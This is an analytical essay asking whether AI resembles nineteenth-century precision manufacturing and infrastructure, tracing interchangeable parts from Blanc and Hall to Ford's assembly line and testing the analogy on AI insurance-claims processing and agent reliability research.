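# Is AI like precision manufacturing? The case for and against seeing AI as infrastructure

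## What is being compared, and what is in dispute?

Precision manufacturing produces interchangeable parts, which are so nearly identical that any one of them fits any assembly without hand fitting. It developed in the nineteenth century along with machine tools, the powered lathes and milling machines that cut metal to a controlled size. Few people outside workshops ever saw a milling machine, but rifles, sewing machines and later cars depended on it. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work people once thought needed a human mind, to follow the same path. They expect it to take over particular tasks, spread slowly through firms that have to reorganise around it, and become something that people build on and rarely think about. Others reply that the industrial past is a poor guide because no lathe could do most kinds of mental work, pursue a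 goal without an operator or carry out the research behind its own successor.

*Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an Ezra Klein Show interview with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, starts from the question "What kind of technology is this?" AI might be something like a new species, in which case historical analogies fail, or it might be similar enough to past revolutions that they can serve as a guide. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy back to this question.

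The words people use for AI make the dispute worse. After President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that advanced AI should be called "super intelligence", Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such terms distort people's understanding of the systems and derail policy. Sinha criticizes grand metaphors, but modest ones such as "tool" and "infrastructure" can mislead in the same way.

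### The basic terms

Most current AI products are built on a *large language model*, a system trained on vast amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they represent the content of the text as well as possible. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that a trained model can choose the next word in a reply to a user. Developers then refine the model, for instance with human judgements of its answers.

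An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, with limited human direction. Baily and colleagues contrast agents, which develop strategies for broad goals and adjust to their surroundings, with tool-based AI, which can only respond to carefully crafted requests. Programming assistants come in both kinds. The earlier "copilots" suggest lines of code for a person to accept or reject, while Anthropic's Claude Code can take on a whole job, such as finding and fixing a bug, and edit the files itself. The same language model can drive either kind, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular system is an agent than whether AI in general is.

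A *general-purpose technology* is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its usual form in 1995, with three properties. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared the spread of electricity with that of information technology, restate them:

- **Pervasiveness:** the technology spreads to most sectors.
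- **Improvement:** it gets better over time and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
- **Innovation spawning:** it makes new products and processes easier to invent.

AI has a fairly good claim to being a general purpose technology. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?*, a study for the OECD, find that generative AI (which produces text, images or code) appears to have all three properties, though they call the evidence early. Baily and colleagues also find the evidence "suggestive". But people on both sides of the dispute can accept the label, because none of the three properties concerns whether the technology acts on its own.

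*Infrastructure* is a shared resource that people value mainly as an input to many other activities. Roads and power grids are the standard examples, though AI companies often use the word for their data centres. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, observes that the greatest gains from electrification came in nearly every industry other than electricity itself, and suggests that AI can follow the same path. The essay also classes AI as capital and as "synthetic labor", so these categories may overlap.

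That leaves *transformative*, the slipperiest of these words. Consultancies apply it to changes in banking; Holden Karnofsky, in an influential definition of 2016, reserved it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to bring order to this. What all transformative change has in common, they propose, is that it is practically irreversible: no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. An attempt to abolish electricity today, for example, would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Beyond that, changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how large they are for their time). From these they build three levels:

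- **Narrowly transformative:** irreversible change in one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative:** change broad enough to reach most important aspects of life, usually with a general rise in productivity. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are their examples.
- **Radically transformative:** change so extreme that it shows up in the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

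Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's table of general-purpose technologies, which draws on earlier historians of technology, includes both electricity and mass production. Likening AI to mass production therefore puts it on the middle level, well above a gadget and below the Industrial Revolution. The argument over AI is mostly about the top level, where effects on the economy and society are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. "Transformative" on its own usually refers to this level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology ever produced change on that scale, though clusters of technologies did. They add that AI may be less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them.

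### Four claims that travel together

People who compare AI with industrial machinery tend to make four claims at once:

1. AI automates tasks, as machines did.
2. Its effects will come slowly.
3. It is infrastructure.
4. It is not an agent.

None of these implies any of the others. A power loom automates weaving but is not infrastructure. Roads are infrastructure, although they don't automate anything. Infrastructure can also include agents, such as the people who run a postal service, who have goals and make decisions. AI could easily turn out the same way. Baily and colleagues describe agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims. If every clinic came to rely on such agents, they would be a shared input, much as the mail is.

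It is also possible to expect AI's effects to arrive slowly and still reject the industrial comparison, as some critics do. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that people who expect a recognisable labour market in 2035 are probably closer to right than wrong, but still thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that "normal" would be an odd word for AI that improved steadily over a few decades until it could substitute for people in much of what they do, even though the change would be gradual.

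The phrase criticized there comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They did not mean "mundane" by "normal," and they say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

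Narayanan, one of the best-known defenders of historical comparison, also doubts the claim that sounds safest, that AI must automate work in the way the comparison suggests. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) object to what they regard as the dominant assumption in Silicon Valley, that AI is "almost entirely" a project of automating human labour. They think developers could steer the technology much further towards augmenting workers.

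Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can coherently accept their economic argument (better capabilities will not remove the barriers to adoption) without their safety argument (people can keep control of AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals), because the two have largely different grounds. They also warn that seeking a midpoint between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far beyond human ability arrives within a few years, risks inconsistency. These positions are compatible, because evidence for one claim can bear on another even when the two are logically independent. For example, an agent that could install itself in a firm's systems, test the result and fix what went wrong would presumably spread faster than a tool that staff must learn to use. Anyone who changes their mind about how independently AI can act therefore has some reason to reconsider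 how quickly it will spread.

### Two questions in one

Asking whether AI is infrastructure or a transformative agent means asking both how large its effects are and whether it acts on its own. Any combination of answers is possible.

Electricity had enormous effects but is not an agent. A generator has no goal, and people decided what to connect to it. The steam engines and spinning machines behind the Industrial Revolution had no goals either. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off without anyone's help, but it changed little beyond comfort and fuel bills. Agency comes in degrees, and choosing between "on" and "off" may barely count. A robot vacuum cleaner, which maps a room, steers around the furniture and returns to its charger, has a fair amount of agency and still has very small effects. A toothbrush, which Narayanan uses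 as an example of a truly mundane technology, has neither agency nor large effects.

It is hard to name a past machine that had both, but some people expect AI to. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking economists to suppose that a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists and to work out what follows. The phrase, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refers to millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest human minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

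Technologies with no agency still differ greatly in how much they affect productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares the light bulb with the dynamo, an early electrical generator. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading. Once everyone had one, output per hour stayed at its higher level, but the light bulb no longer added to its growth. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology that kept prompting new inventions, so it raised growth for much longer.

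Radical effects may not require a humanlike agent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could come from a single human-level intelligence or from many separate AI services that together perform most economically relevant tasks. Conversely, a highly autonomous system might change very little if nobody trusted it with anything important.

Once the two questions are separated, the normal-technology position looks less like the "infrastructure" half of the slogan. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The original essay's leading examples were electricity and the internet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place electricity a level below the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" covers a wide range of impacts. Narayanan also does not deny that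 AI agents exist, since the research team he leads at Princeton evaluates them. He and Kapoor reject the idea that AI itself determines its future, and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. "AI is not an agent" can thus mean that no AI system carries out long tasks by itself, which is already false, or that people and institutions still decide where the technology goes, which is the claim worth debating.

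### Who holds what

The normal-technology camp, led by Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to have very large effects, but over decades and with people still in charge. Economists of general-purpose technology, such as Baily and colleagues, expect AI to raise productivity growth for a long time and count agents among the inventions it has prompted. Economists of transformative AI, such as Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, want their profession to rework its models and institutions before systems with human-level abilities arrive. A superintelligence camp expects AI to start building better versions of itself, with unprecedented consequences. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 per cent chance of AI reaching that point by 2028. Some historians of technology study how people are taking up generative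 AI and find it, in Lee Vinsel's words, "boring even" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

None of these camps grew out of a study of interchangeable parts, and AI's comparison with them has no single founding text. The most developed scholarly version is the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms, industries and countries. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarizes Ding's book as arguing that nations rise by adopting general-purpose technologies broadly, not by dominating a few leading industries. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding directly links the American spread of machine tools and interchangeable manufacture to how AI may spread now. Ding's argument is about how fast and how widely a technology spreads. It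 doesn't depend on whether a milling machine and an AI agent are the same sort of thing, so a reader could accept all of Ding's history and still believe that AI will act on its own.

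## How did interchangeable parts lead to mass production?

The American manufacturing methods that Ding compares with AI grew out of armies' desire for guns that soldiers could repair with spare parts. Eighteenth-century gunsmiths filed each piece of a musket to fit the pieces next to it. A part from another musket would probably not fit, so a soldier with a broken spring needed a gunsmith. About 150 years passed between the first serious French attempt at interchangeable parts and Henry Ford's assembly line, and for much of that time interchangeable parts cost more than parts fitted by hand.

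### Locks filed by hand

In 1765 General Jean-Baptiste Vaquette de Gribeauval, France's inspector of artillery, began to standardise the army's weapons and their parts. By the early 1780s, French workshops were making gun carriages and musket locks (the firing mechanisms) that interchanged impressively well for the time, according to *Money, the market, and the military origins of the American System* (Trebat, 2025). Skilled workers made them with hand tools, and even prominent engineers thought machines could never do this work.

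Honoré Blanc, a gunsmith whom Gribeauval supported, concentrated on the lock. As Brand recounts in *Precision*, a popular history, Blanc kept an ideal model of each part. Workers filed copies of it, using jigs to guide the shaping and gauges to check the result. In 1785 Blanc took 25 locks apart in front of officials, shook the pieces in boxes and built 25 working locks from pieces picked at random.

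Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, visited Blanc's workshop and wrote about it to John Jay, the secretary of foreign affairs, on 30 August 1785. Jefferson had assembled several locks from the mixed parts of fifty, and the parts fitted perfectly. But Blanc had finished only the lock, not the barrel or stock, and it would be two or three years before he could supply muskets in any quantity. He also expected to sell a musket for two livres less than the usual price. People therefore hoped that interchangeability would save money from its first successful demonstration, but it took far longer to do so.

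The work in France stalled after the Revolution. Brand blames craftsmen who defended their trade, revolutionaries who wrecked Blanc's workshop and a later head of artillery who insisted that interchangeable parts were neither achievable nor desirable. The historian Ken Alder calls the result fifty years of "technical amnesia". Trebat also points to the loss of government support, but adds that nobody had yet invented machine tools that could make the precise cuts. Both explanations can be true. With steady funding, France could have gone on making the locks, but without machine tools it would still have needed many skilled workers to file them by hand.

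The tools of the time were crude. *English and American Tool Builders* (Roe, 1916) lists the machinist's main equipment in 1775 as a hammer, a chisel and a file. James Watt complained that an 18-inch steam engine cylinder was three-eighths of an inch out of round at its worst point. John Wilkinson solved that problem with a boring machine whose cutting bar ran through the cylinder to a support at the far end. Over the next few decades, British engineers developed most of the general machine tools, partly by using better machines to build better ones.

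They also built what may have been the first factory to use machine tools for mass production. The Royal Navy needed wooden pulley blocks for its ships, and by 1808 its dockyard at Portsmouth was making 130,000 a year, almost entirely by machine. Yet Roe found that this machinery ran for two generations with little or no influence on the rest of British manufacturing.

### Why historians dropped the Whitney story

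Generations of Americans learned that Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, also invented interchangeable parts. In 1798 the War Department ordered 10,000 muskets from Whitney and paid him a cash advance. The order was enormous for its time. Even forty years later, the federal armories made only about 22,000 arms a year. In the best-known version of the legend, Whitney brought Jefferson ten muskets in pieces and assembled them on the spot. *Thomas Jefferson & Interchangeable Parts* (Cramer, 2016) sets out to trace this story.

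Whitney claimed in the 1820s to have made interchangeable parts, and his first biographer, Denison Olmsted, repeated the claim in 1832. According to the Linda Hall Library, reputable historians kept repeating it until 1960, when Robert Woodbury of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the evidence. Woodbury found that the idea had begun in Europe well before Whitney, and that Whitney's factory had not used interchangeable parts. Roe credits Whitney with building the first milling machine, which shapes metal with a rotating cutter, in about 1818, but Trebat credits Simeon North, another arms contractor. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who invented interchangeable parts?* (2011) describes Whitney as a promoter and names the Ordnance Department, which was responsible for the army's weapons, as the "prime mover".

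A demonstration with ten guns proves very little, because a gunsmith can file ten sets of parts to match beforehand. Samuel Colt did something like this at London's Great Exhibition of 1851, where he mixed and reassembled the parts of ten specially prepared revolvers. Hintz, in an article for the National Museum of American History, puts Colt among the first to achieve interchangeable parts on a mass scale. But the historian David Hounshell is probably the better guide, because his *From the American System to Mass Production 1800-1932* draws on both archival research and field trials. In a passage that Brand quotes, Hounshell judges that the parts of Colt's revolvers "did not come close to being interchangeable".

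### The armories turn to machines

The United States had two federal armories, at Springfield, Massachusetts, and Harpers Ferry, Virginia. By 1815 Springfield had divided musket making into many separate jobs and had started to check the results with precision instruments. The War of 1812 gave the army a stronger reason to continue, because soldiers could have repaired large numbers of damaged guns in the field if the parts had been interchangeable. Ordnance officers came to believe that uniform parts "would be worth almost any price", in Hounshell's words. In 1813 the War Department ordered 20,000 pistols from North on the condition that any part of one would fit any other.

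Wooden gunstocks were a separate problem, because their irregular curves seemed to require carving by hand. Around 1818, Thomas Blanchard, who had studied descriptions of the Portsmouth machinery, built the first version of a lathe to carve them. The lathe slowly turned a metal model of the stock alongside a wooden blank. As a guide wheel rolled over the model, a linked cutting wheel made the same movements against the wood, carving a copy in about nine minutes. The Springfield Armory took Blanchard on as a contractor and provided income, materials and power. By 1826 he had added a sequence of 14 special-purpose machines to cut the recesses for the barrel and lock, and 17 men could do work that had previously taken 75.

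John Hall went further at Harpers Ferry by making interchangeable metal parts with machines. He had designed a rifle that loaded from the rear of the barrel instead of the muzzle, and in 1819 the War Department ordered 1,000 and agreed to pay for developing the manufacturing process as well. Hall's machines were made entirely of metal, while other shops still used wooden frames, and they could run at up to 3,000 revolutions a minute without vibrating.

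The armory's own director, James Stubblefield, tried to stop Hall's project and in 1826 prompted a congressional investigation into its cost. *Harpers Ferry Armory and New Technology* (Merritt Roe Smith, 1980) describes how the armory's top jobs depended on local political and economic connections, so the quarrel was probably about more than machinery. But three expert examiners watched the machines for three weeks and reported that Hall had achieved a uniformity that gunmakers considered almost impossible.

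A flood at Harpers Ferry in 1852 provided a better test than a staged demonstration, because nobody could have prepared the guns for it. The flood soaked 9,000 muskets, which workers had to take apart and clean. They put the muskets back together without matching the parts to their original guns, and Brand reports that every one worked.

### How to make a part interchangeable

When a gunsmith fits a pin to a hole by hand so that it turns freely, only the difference between their sizes has to be right. If the hole comes out slightly large, a slightly large pin will do. For parts to be interchangeable, each size has to be right separately. If every pin measures between 4.98 and 5.00 millimetres, and every hole between 5.01 and 5.03, the tightest possible pair has a gap of 0.01 millimetres and the loosest a gap of 0.05. Any pin will then turn in any hole, including one drilled years later in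 another town.

This is much harder than making a single gun that works. The writer Simon Winchester, whom Brand quotes, estimates that a lock would work if its parts were accurate to about a fifth of a millimetre, but that Hall needed a fiftieth to make them interchange. Hall's system, with later refinements, went roughly as follows:

1. A skilled worker makes one part as close to perfect as possible. It becomes the model, and nobody puts it in a gun.
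2. Toolmakers copy its dimensions into gauges of hardened steel. A later kind, the go/no-go gauge, has two gaps set to the largest and smallest permitted sizes. A good rod passes through the wider gap and sticks at the narrower one, so checking it takes no measurement and hardly any judgement.
3. Toolmakers also build fixtures, which clamp each blank in the same position under the cutter. It helps to position the blank from the same point every time. If each cut takes its position from the previous cut, small errors add up.
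4. The blank passes along a row of machines, each of which makes one cut. Because a machine does nothing else, nobody has to reset it between jobs.
5. The worker checks the part with one set of gauges and an inspector checks it again with another. Gauges wear down with use, so Hall kept a third set as masters to settle any disagreement between the other two. There were 63 gauges in each set.
6. An assembler takes any example of each part and puts the lock together. If the job calls for a file, something went wrong at an earlier step.

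Brand gives Blanc's hand-filed parts a tolerance of a thousandth of an inch, or about a fortieth of a millimetre. If that figure and the one for Hall's parts are both right, Hall's were only slightly more accurate than the ones that impressed Jefferson, and the larger difference was in who could make them.

### What happened to the gunsmith's skill?

Most of Hall's machine operators were boys between 12 and 15. They earned 35 cents a day, while the shop's skilled men earned $1.75. Because the machines stopped by themselves at the end of a cut, one boy could look after three or four. Hall boasted that one boy with these machines could do more work than ten men with files, and more accurately.

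But Hall also employed as many mechanics to work on the machines as operators to run them. At those rates of pay, the skilled mechanics would have received five-sixths of the wages. The shop still depended heavily on skilled workers, but they now built and maintained machines, fixtures and gauges instead of making each gun. A boy could check a part by pushing it into a gauge because a toolmaker had already used his judgement in making the gauge.

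This was a serious loss for a gunsmith who knew how to make a whole lock. But people who could build or repair the new machines did well, and other manufacturers were keen to hire people with armory experience. Trebat suspects that some later manufacturers adopted the methods partly because they wanted a less skilled workforce. The change was also slower and less complete than Hall's shop might suggest. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms*, a history of the Springfield armory by Malone, Raber and colleagues (1989), reports that some hand work survived there even when the armory began making bolt-action rifles in the 1890s.

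### Who paid while it was expensive?

Many economic historians have attributed the American lead to markets. High wages gave firms a reason to replace workers with machines, cheap wood and other materials made experiments affordable, and relatively equal incomes created a large market for standard goods. The historian David Landes wrote that "money and the market" drove the American search for interchangeability.

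Trebat thinks this explanation gets the origins wrong. High wages and cheap materials affected the whole economy, but nearly all the basic machines and procedures came from a single industry, arms-making, between 1810 and 1840. The United States was also not obviously a better place for machinery than Britain. British manufacturers used more capital per worker in 1860, and the British economy was at least as large until about then. Four of the six large private arms factories that Trebat traces in the 1840 census had federal contracts. The other two, including Colt's first company, went bankrupt in 1842.

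Smith puts the cost of developing uniform standards at more than two million dollars over forty years, and argues that only the federal government could have paid it. Hounshell finds that the War Department never really expected large savings and would have accepted handmade guns if they had been uniform.

The examiners of 1826 predicted that Hall's machines, though expensive to build, would turn out large quantities of rifles cheaply. If the machines and gauges cost *F*, and each gun then costs *s* less to make than it would by hand, the investment pays for itself after *F*/*s* guns, a number that a workshop with small and irregular orders may never reach. In 1854, a British parliamentary committee asked a leading gunsmith whether he would introduce machinery to make 500,000 guns a year, and he answered that he could not make them without it. Still, Trebat finds no evidence that the American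 methods were cost-efficient in the middle of the century.

I think Trebat makes a strong case for where the methods came from, but he explains less about how makers of consumer goods came to use them. Malone and colleagues credit the armory system with "enormous but very specialized strengths" and warn that historians have often exaggerated its influence elsewhere.

### Sewing machines and bicycles

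The U.S. government made it easy to copy manufacturing methods. Contractors who wanted more work had to share their inventions with the national armories royalty-free, and visitors could draw the machines. Workers also took their knowledge from shop to shop. British officials who toured American factories in the 1850s called what they saw the "American system of manufactures"; historians also call it *armory practice*. Invention & Technology reports that Britain ordered 152 metalworking machines for its Enfield armory after seeing the work of one Vermont firm, Robbins & Lawrence.

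Methods for making rifles were also useful for making sewing machines. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg attributed this to *technological convergence*, meaning that products that look unrelated to customers can require the same manufacturing operations, such as turning, drilling and milling small pieces of metal. A firm that solved a problem for gunmakers could sell the resulting machine to other industries. The turret lathe, which holds several cutting tools and rotates each into place, began with an army order for 30,000 gunlocks in 1845. Manufacturers later adapted it for sewing machines, watches, typewriters, bicycles and cars.

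The Wheeler and Wilson company is the clearest case of arms-making methods moving directly into another industry. It built its first sewing machines by hand, making about 2,700 in three years. According to Financial History (2023), in 1856 it hired three machinists from the arms industry, who brought in gauges, jigs and fixtures. Only the needle still required skilled handwork. The company made almost 4,600 machines in 1857 and more than 174,000 in 1872, its best year.

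Yet Singer overtook it without interchangeable parts. Singer's machines were among the most expensive on the market, and the company relied on showrooms, instalment plans and women who taught customers to sew. In 1870 it contracted production out to an arms manufacturer but soon ended the arrangement, because its managers thought the work was sloppy and believed a good sewing machine needed hand filing. Trebat dates Singer's decisive move towards interchangeability to the late 1870s and early 1880s, when distant sales had made repairs harder to manage. Brand says Singer was still working without interchangeable parts in 1886, when it was producing a million machines a year. On either account, Singer was about half a century behind Hall in making parts interchangeable.

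The McCormick company, which made harvesting machines, also waited to adopt the system until the early 1880s, when it hired a superintendent who had worked on firearms and sewing machines. Wickham Skinner, who reviewed Hounshell's book, was struck by how slowly such a sensible-looking system spread. He thought the main reason was that it required changes in how managers thought, how workers worked and how the whole plant was run. I think Singer's managers also had little reason to hurry while customers kept buying hand-fitted machines.

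Bicycle makers brought the methods to maturity in consumer goods over a century after Blanc's demonstration. Albert Pope set up production in a Connecticut factory that had made rifles and then sewing machines, and Brand describes the hundreds of machined parts in Pope's bicycles as perfectly interchangeable. By the mid-1890s American firms were selling more than a million bicycles a year. Western Wheel Works, a former toy factory in Chicago, found a cheaper method, which Pope and later Ford copied. It pressed parts out of sheet steel instead of forging and milling each one from solid metal.

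### Ford's line at Highland Park

By the time Ford opened the Highland Park factory near Detroit, it could buy machine tools and hard cutting steels and hire experienced toolmakers. The next step, the moving assembly line, required interchangeable parts because a worker who stops to file a part to fit holds up everyone else on the line.

Henry Ford's *My Life and Work* (1922) dates the company's first assembly-line experiment to about 1 April 1913. It involved the flywheel magneto, which supplied the electricity for the engine's spark. One man had built each magneto alone. Ford's managers split the job into 29 operations along a line, then adjusted the line's height and speed. They settled on 44 inches a minute after finding 60 too fast and 18 too slow. The company then applied the same idea to engines and to the chassis, the frame with its mechanical parts attached.

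| Assembly | Labour time before | First result | After further changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magneto | about 20 minutes | 13 minutes 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Engine | 9 hours 54 minutes | 5 hours 56 minutes | – |
| Chassis | 12 hours 28 minutes | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |

In the first chassis trial, a rope and windlass dragged the frame past piles of parts while six assemblers walked alongside. By early 1914 the line was at waist height, each worker made fewer movements, and assembling a chassis took about an eighth as much labour as before. That figure excludes the car's body, which workers added outside.

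These numbers measure labour, though they are easy to misread as the time between one finished product and the next. The Henry Ford's museum article *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), for example, describes a magneto leaving the line every 13 minutes and a finished Model T every 93. Automobile and American Life (2010) quotes a 1915 study of the factory, which found that 29 men turned out 132 magnetos an hour. That is one about every 27 seconds, which for 29 men adds up to 13 minutes of work. Workers on three parallel lines could put together more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, or about one every 24 seconds, according to the museum's page on a 1914 photograph of the assembly line.

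Ford denied that the company had taken the skill out of work. He wrote that it had "put a higher skill into planning, management, and tool building" so that unskilled people could benefit from that skill. New workers learned their jobs in a few hours or days. In the foundry, about 5 per cent of the men were thoroughly skilled, and the rest needed to know only one operation. Hall's shop had divided work in much the same way, on a far smaller scale. Only about 10 per cent of Ford's tools were special designs, and the rest were standard machines adjusted for a particular job.

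A Model T touring car cost $850 at the start of 1909. By 1916 the Model T's price had fallen to $360 and sales had more than tripled since 1912, according to *Moving Assembly Line at Ford*. The cheapest Model T eventually sold for $260. The assembly line can't explain the whole fall from 1909 to 1916, because more than four of those years came before it. But it did make further price cuts possible, and each cut brought in more buyers, whose orders justified more spending on production. The War Department had to guarantee demand for uniform guns, whereas Ford's demand came from ordinary customers, who bought some 15 million Model Ts.

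## How closely does AI resemble precision manufacturing?

Insurance claims are a good test case because insurers already handle them on something like a production line. Someone checks that the policy was in force, works out what caused the loss, looks for exclusions and calculates a payment. Language models can now attempt each of these steps.

People who call AI a factory mean one of two things. Sracic, in *Stop Calling It the Cloud. It's a Factory*, treats the data centre as the factory, text from the internet as the raw material, and the trained model as the finished product, which other firms use as they would steel. Others treat the model as a machine on the factory floor and the product as whatever it helps to make, such as a settled claim. The second version is closer to Hall's rifle works and easier to test.

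The label is also useful to the people who choose it. Sracic, writing in July 2026 to answer opposition to data centres, promises work for electricians and pipefitters. The chip maker NVIDIA promotes its products in *AI Factories Are Redefining Data Centers and Enabling the Next Era*. An investor's newsletter, Air Street Press' *From AI datacenter to AI factory*, calls the term "a deliberate rhetorical move" that aligns the industry with the language of industrial policy. In Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025), the writer Erik Larson argues that AI is "still just automation" in order to deny that it is, or is about to become, a mind. Even if he is right, an insurer couldn't tell from his argument whether a model will decide the same claim the same way twice.

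### A claim on the production line

Insurance claims divide quite naturally into steps. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test that researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities gave to six language models, contains 3,780 car, property and health claims. A language model wrote the case files from rules that experts helped write. Each claim involves about 23 true-or-false judgements. For example, a clause about disclosure becomes separate questions about whether the customer told the truth, whether any omission was deliberate or grossly negligent, whether it affected the insurer's decision to sell the policy, and whether the insurer already knew. The answers feed into three larger decisions, on eligibility, the cause of the loss and coverage, which determine whether the insurer should pay and how much.

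Writing the rules down moves some of the experts' skill into the system, much as a toolmaker put skill into a gauge. Training can do the same without anyone stating a rule. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) further trained models on millions of past warranty claims to read a description of a fault and recommend a response. The experience of past staff is now in the models' parameters, though nobody can inspect those as easily as a steel gauge. The system covers only an early step and is meant to speed up the work of adjusters, who still make the decisions. Claims leaders seem to favour this division of labour, judging by the headline of a trade report by Davis (2026), *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*.

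The costs are also partly similar. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares factories, which spread the cost of machinery over a large output, with AI models, which are expensive to train but can then draft or translate for almost nothing. But a gunmaker had to buy special-purpose machines and recover their cost from guns alone, while an insurer can rent a model whose training costs are shared with other users, such as programmers and translators. Beyond the rent, the insurer pays only for its own rules, tests and connections to its records. A small insurer may therefore be able to automate at a volume too low for a small gunmaker to have recovered the cost of its machines.

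The savings in labour look modest so far. The American insurer Hippo designed its new AI workflow to let its current staff handle 30 to 35 per cent more claims, according to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026). If it works as planned, each claim will take about a quarter less staff time, a far smaller saving than Ford's moving line made in assembling a chassis.

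### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A job of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and about 90 per cent of the time if each is 99.9 per cent reliable.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the longest job a model can finish with a given chance of success *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For an even chance of success, the limit is 69 steps if the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. An improvement that barely shows on a test of single questions can therefore let a model finish jobs ten times as long.

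The insurance results fit the formula surprisingly well. The most accurate model got 95.48 per cent of individual rules right. Given the number of rules in each type of claim, the formula predicts that a model with that accuracy would get every rule right in about 36 per cent of claims. The highest share any model achieved was 36.90 per cent, though it may have been a different model. The fit is probably this good because the researchers asked about each rule in a separate request, so one mistake could not lead to another.

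Human experts did slightly worse on individual rules, at 93.99 per cent, but got every rule right in 92.46 per cent of the claims they reviewed. If their mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been about 24 per cent, so the mistakes must have been clustered in a few claims. The figures imply that the experts got roughly four rules in five wrong in those claims, which is odd enough to call for some caution. Still, the effect of clustering is familiar from manufacturing. Most of a workshop's guns will be fine if its defective parts all come from one bad batch, but hardly any will be if the same number of defective parts are scattered at random.

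A model can get one rule wrong and still reach the right decision on a claim. The six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent for the experts. But the models got both the decision and the amount right in only 48 to 73 per cent of cases.

The assumption that every step is equally reliable is also doubtful. Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. The larger models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model's accuracy fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse. Models that reason before they answer largely avoided this problem. One such model, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn in 2025.

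Other evidence on longer tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks and 22.2 per cent of tasks about four times as long, below the 33 per cent given by raising the short-task rate to the fourth power. However, the ten models in the study averaged 76.3 per cent on short tasks and 50.5 per cent on long ones, well above what the same calculation gives.

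Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined AI agents' results on software tasks collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The results fitted fairly well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. On that model, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task that takes a person one day has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. It can be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

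However, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted new evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. Two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of how long a task agents could do with 99 per cent reliability differed by a factor of twenty.

Even the falling failure rate may be an illusion. Ord had suspected this earlier, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically how it could happen. If some claims are easy and others hard, each with its own constant risk of error, the hard ones tend to fail early, so the longer ones that succeed are mostly easy. The average failure rate then appears to fall with length, although no single claim becomes safer as the work goes on. Zhao used repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate this effect from a real fall in risk. For five leading models in METR's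 older data, the results counted against a falling failure rate, given several assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human working times.

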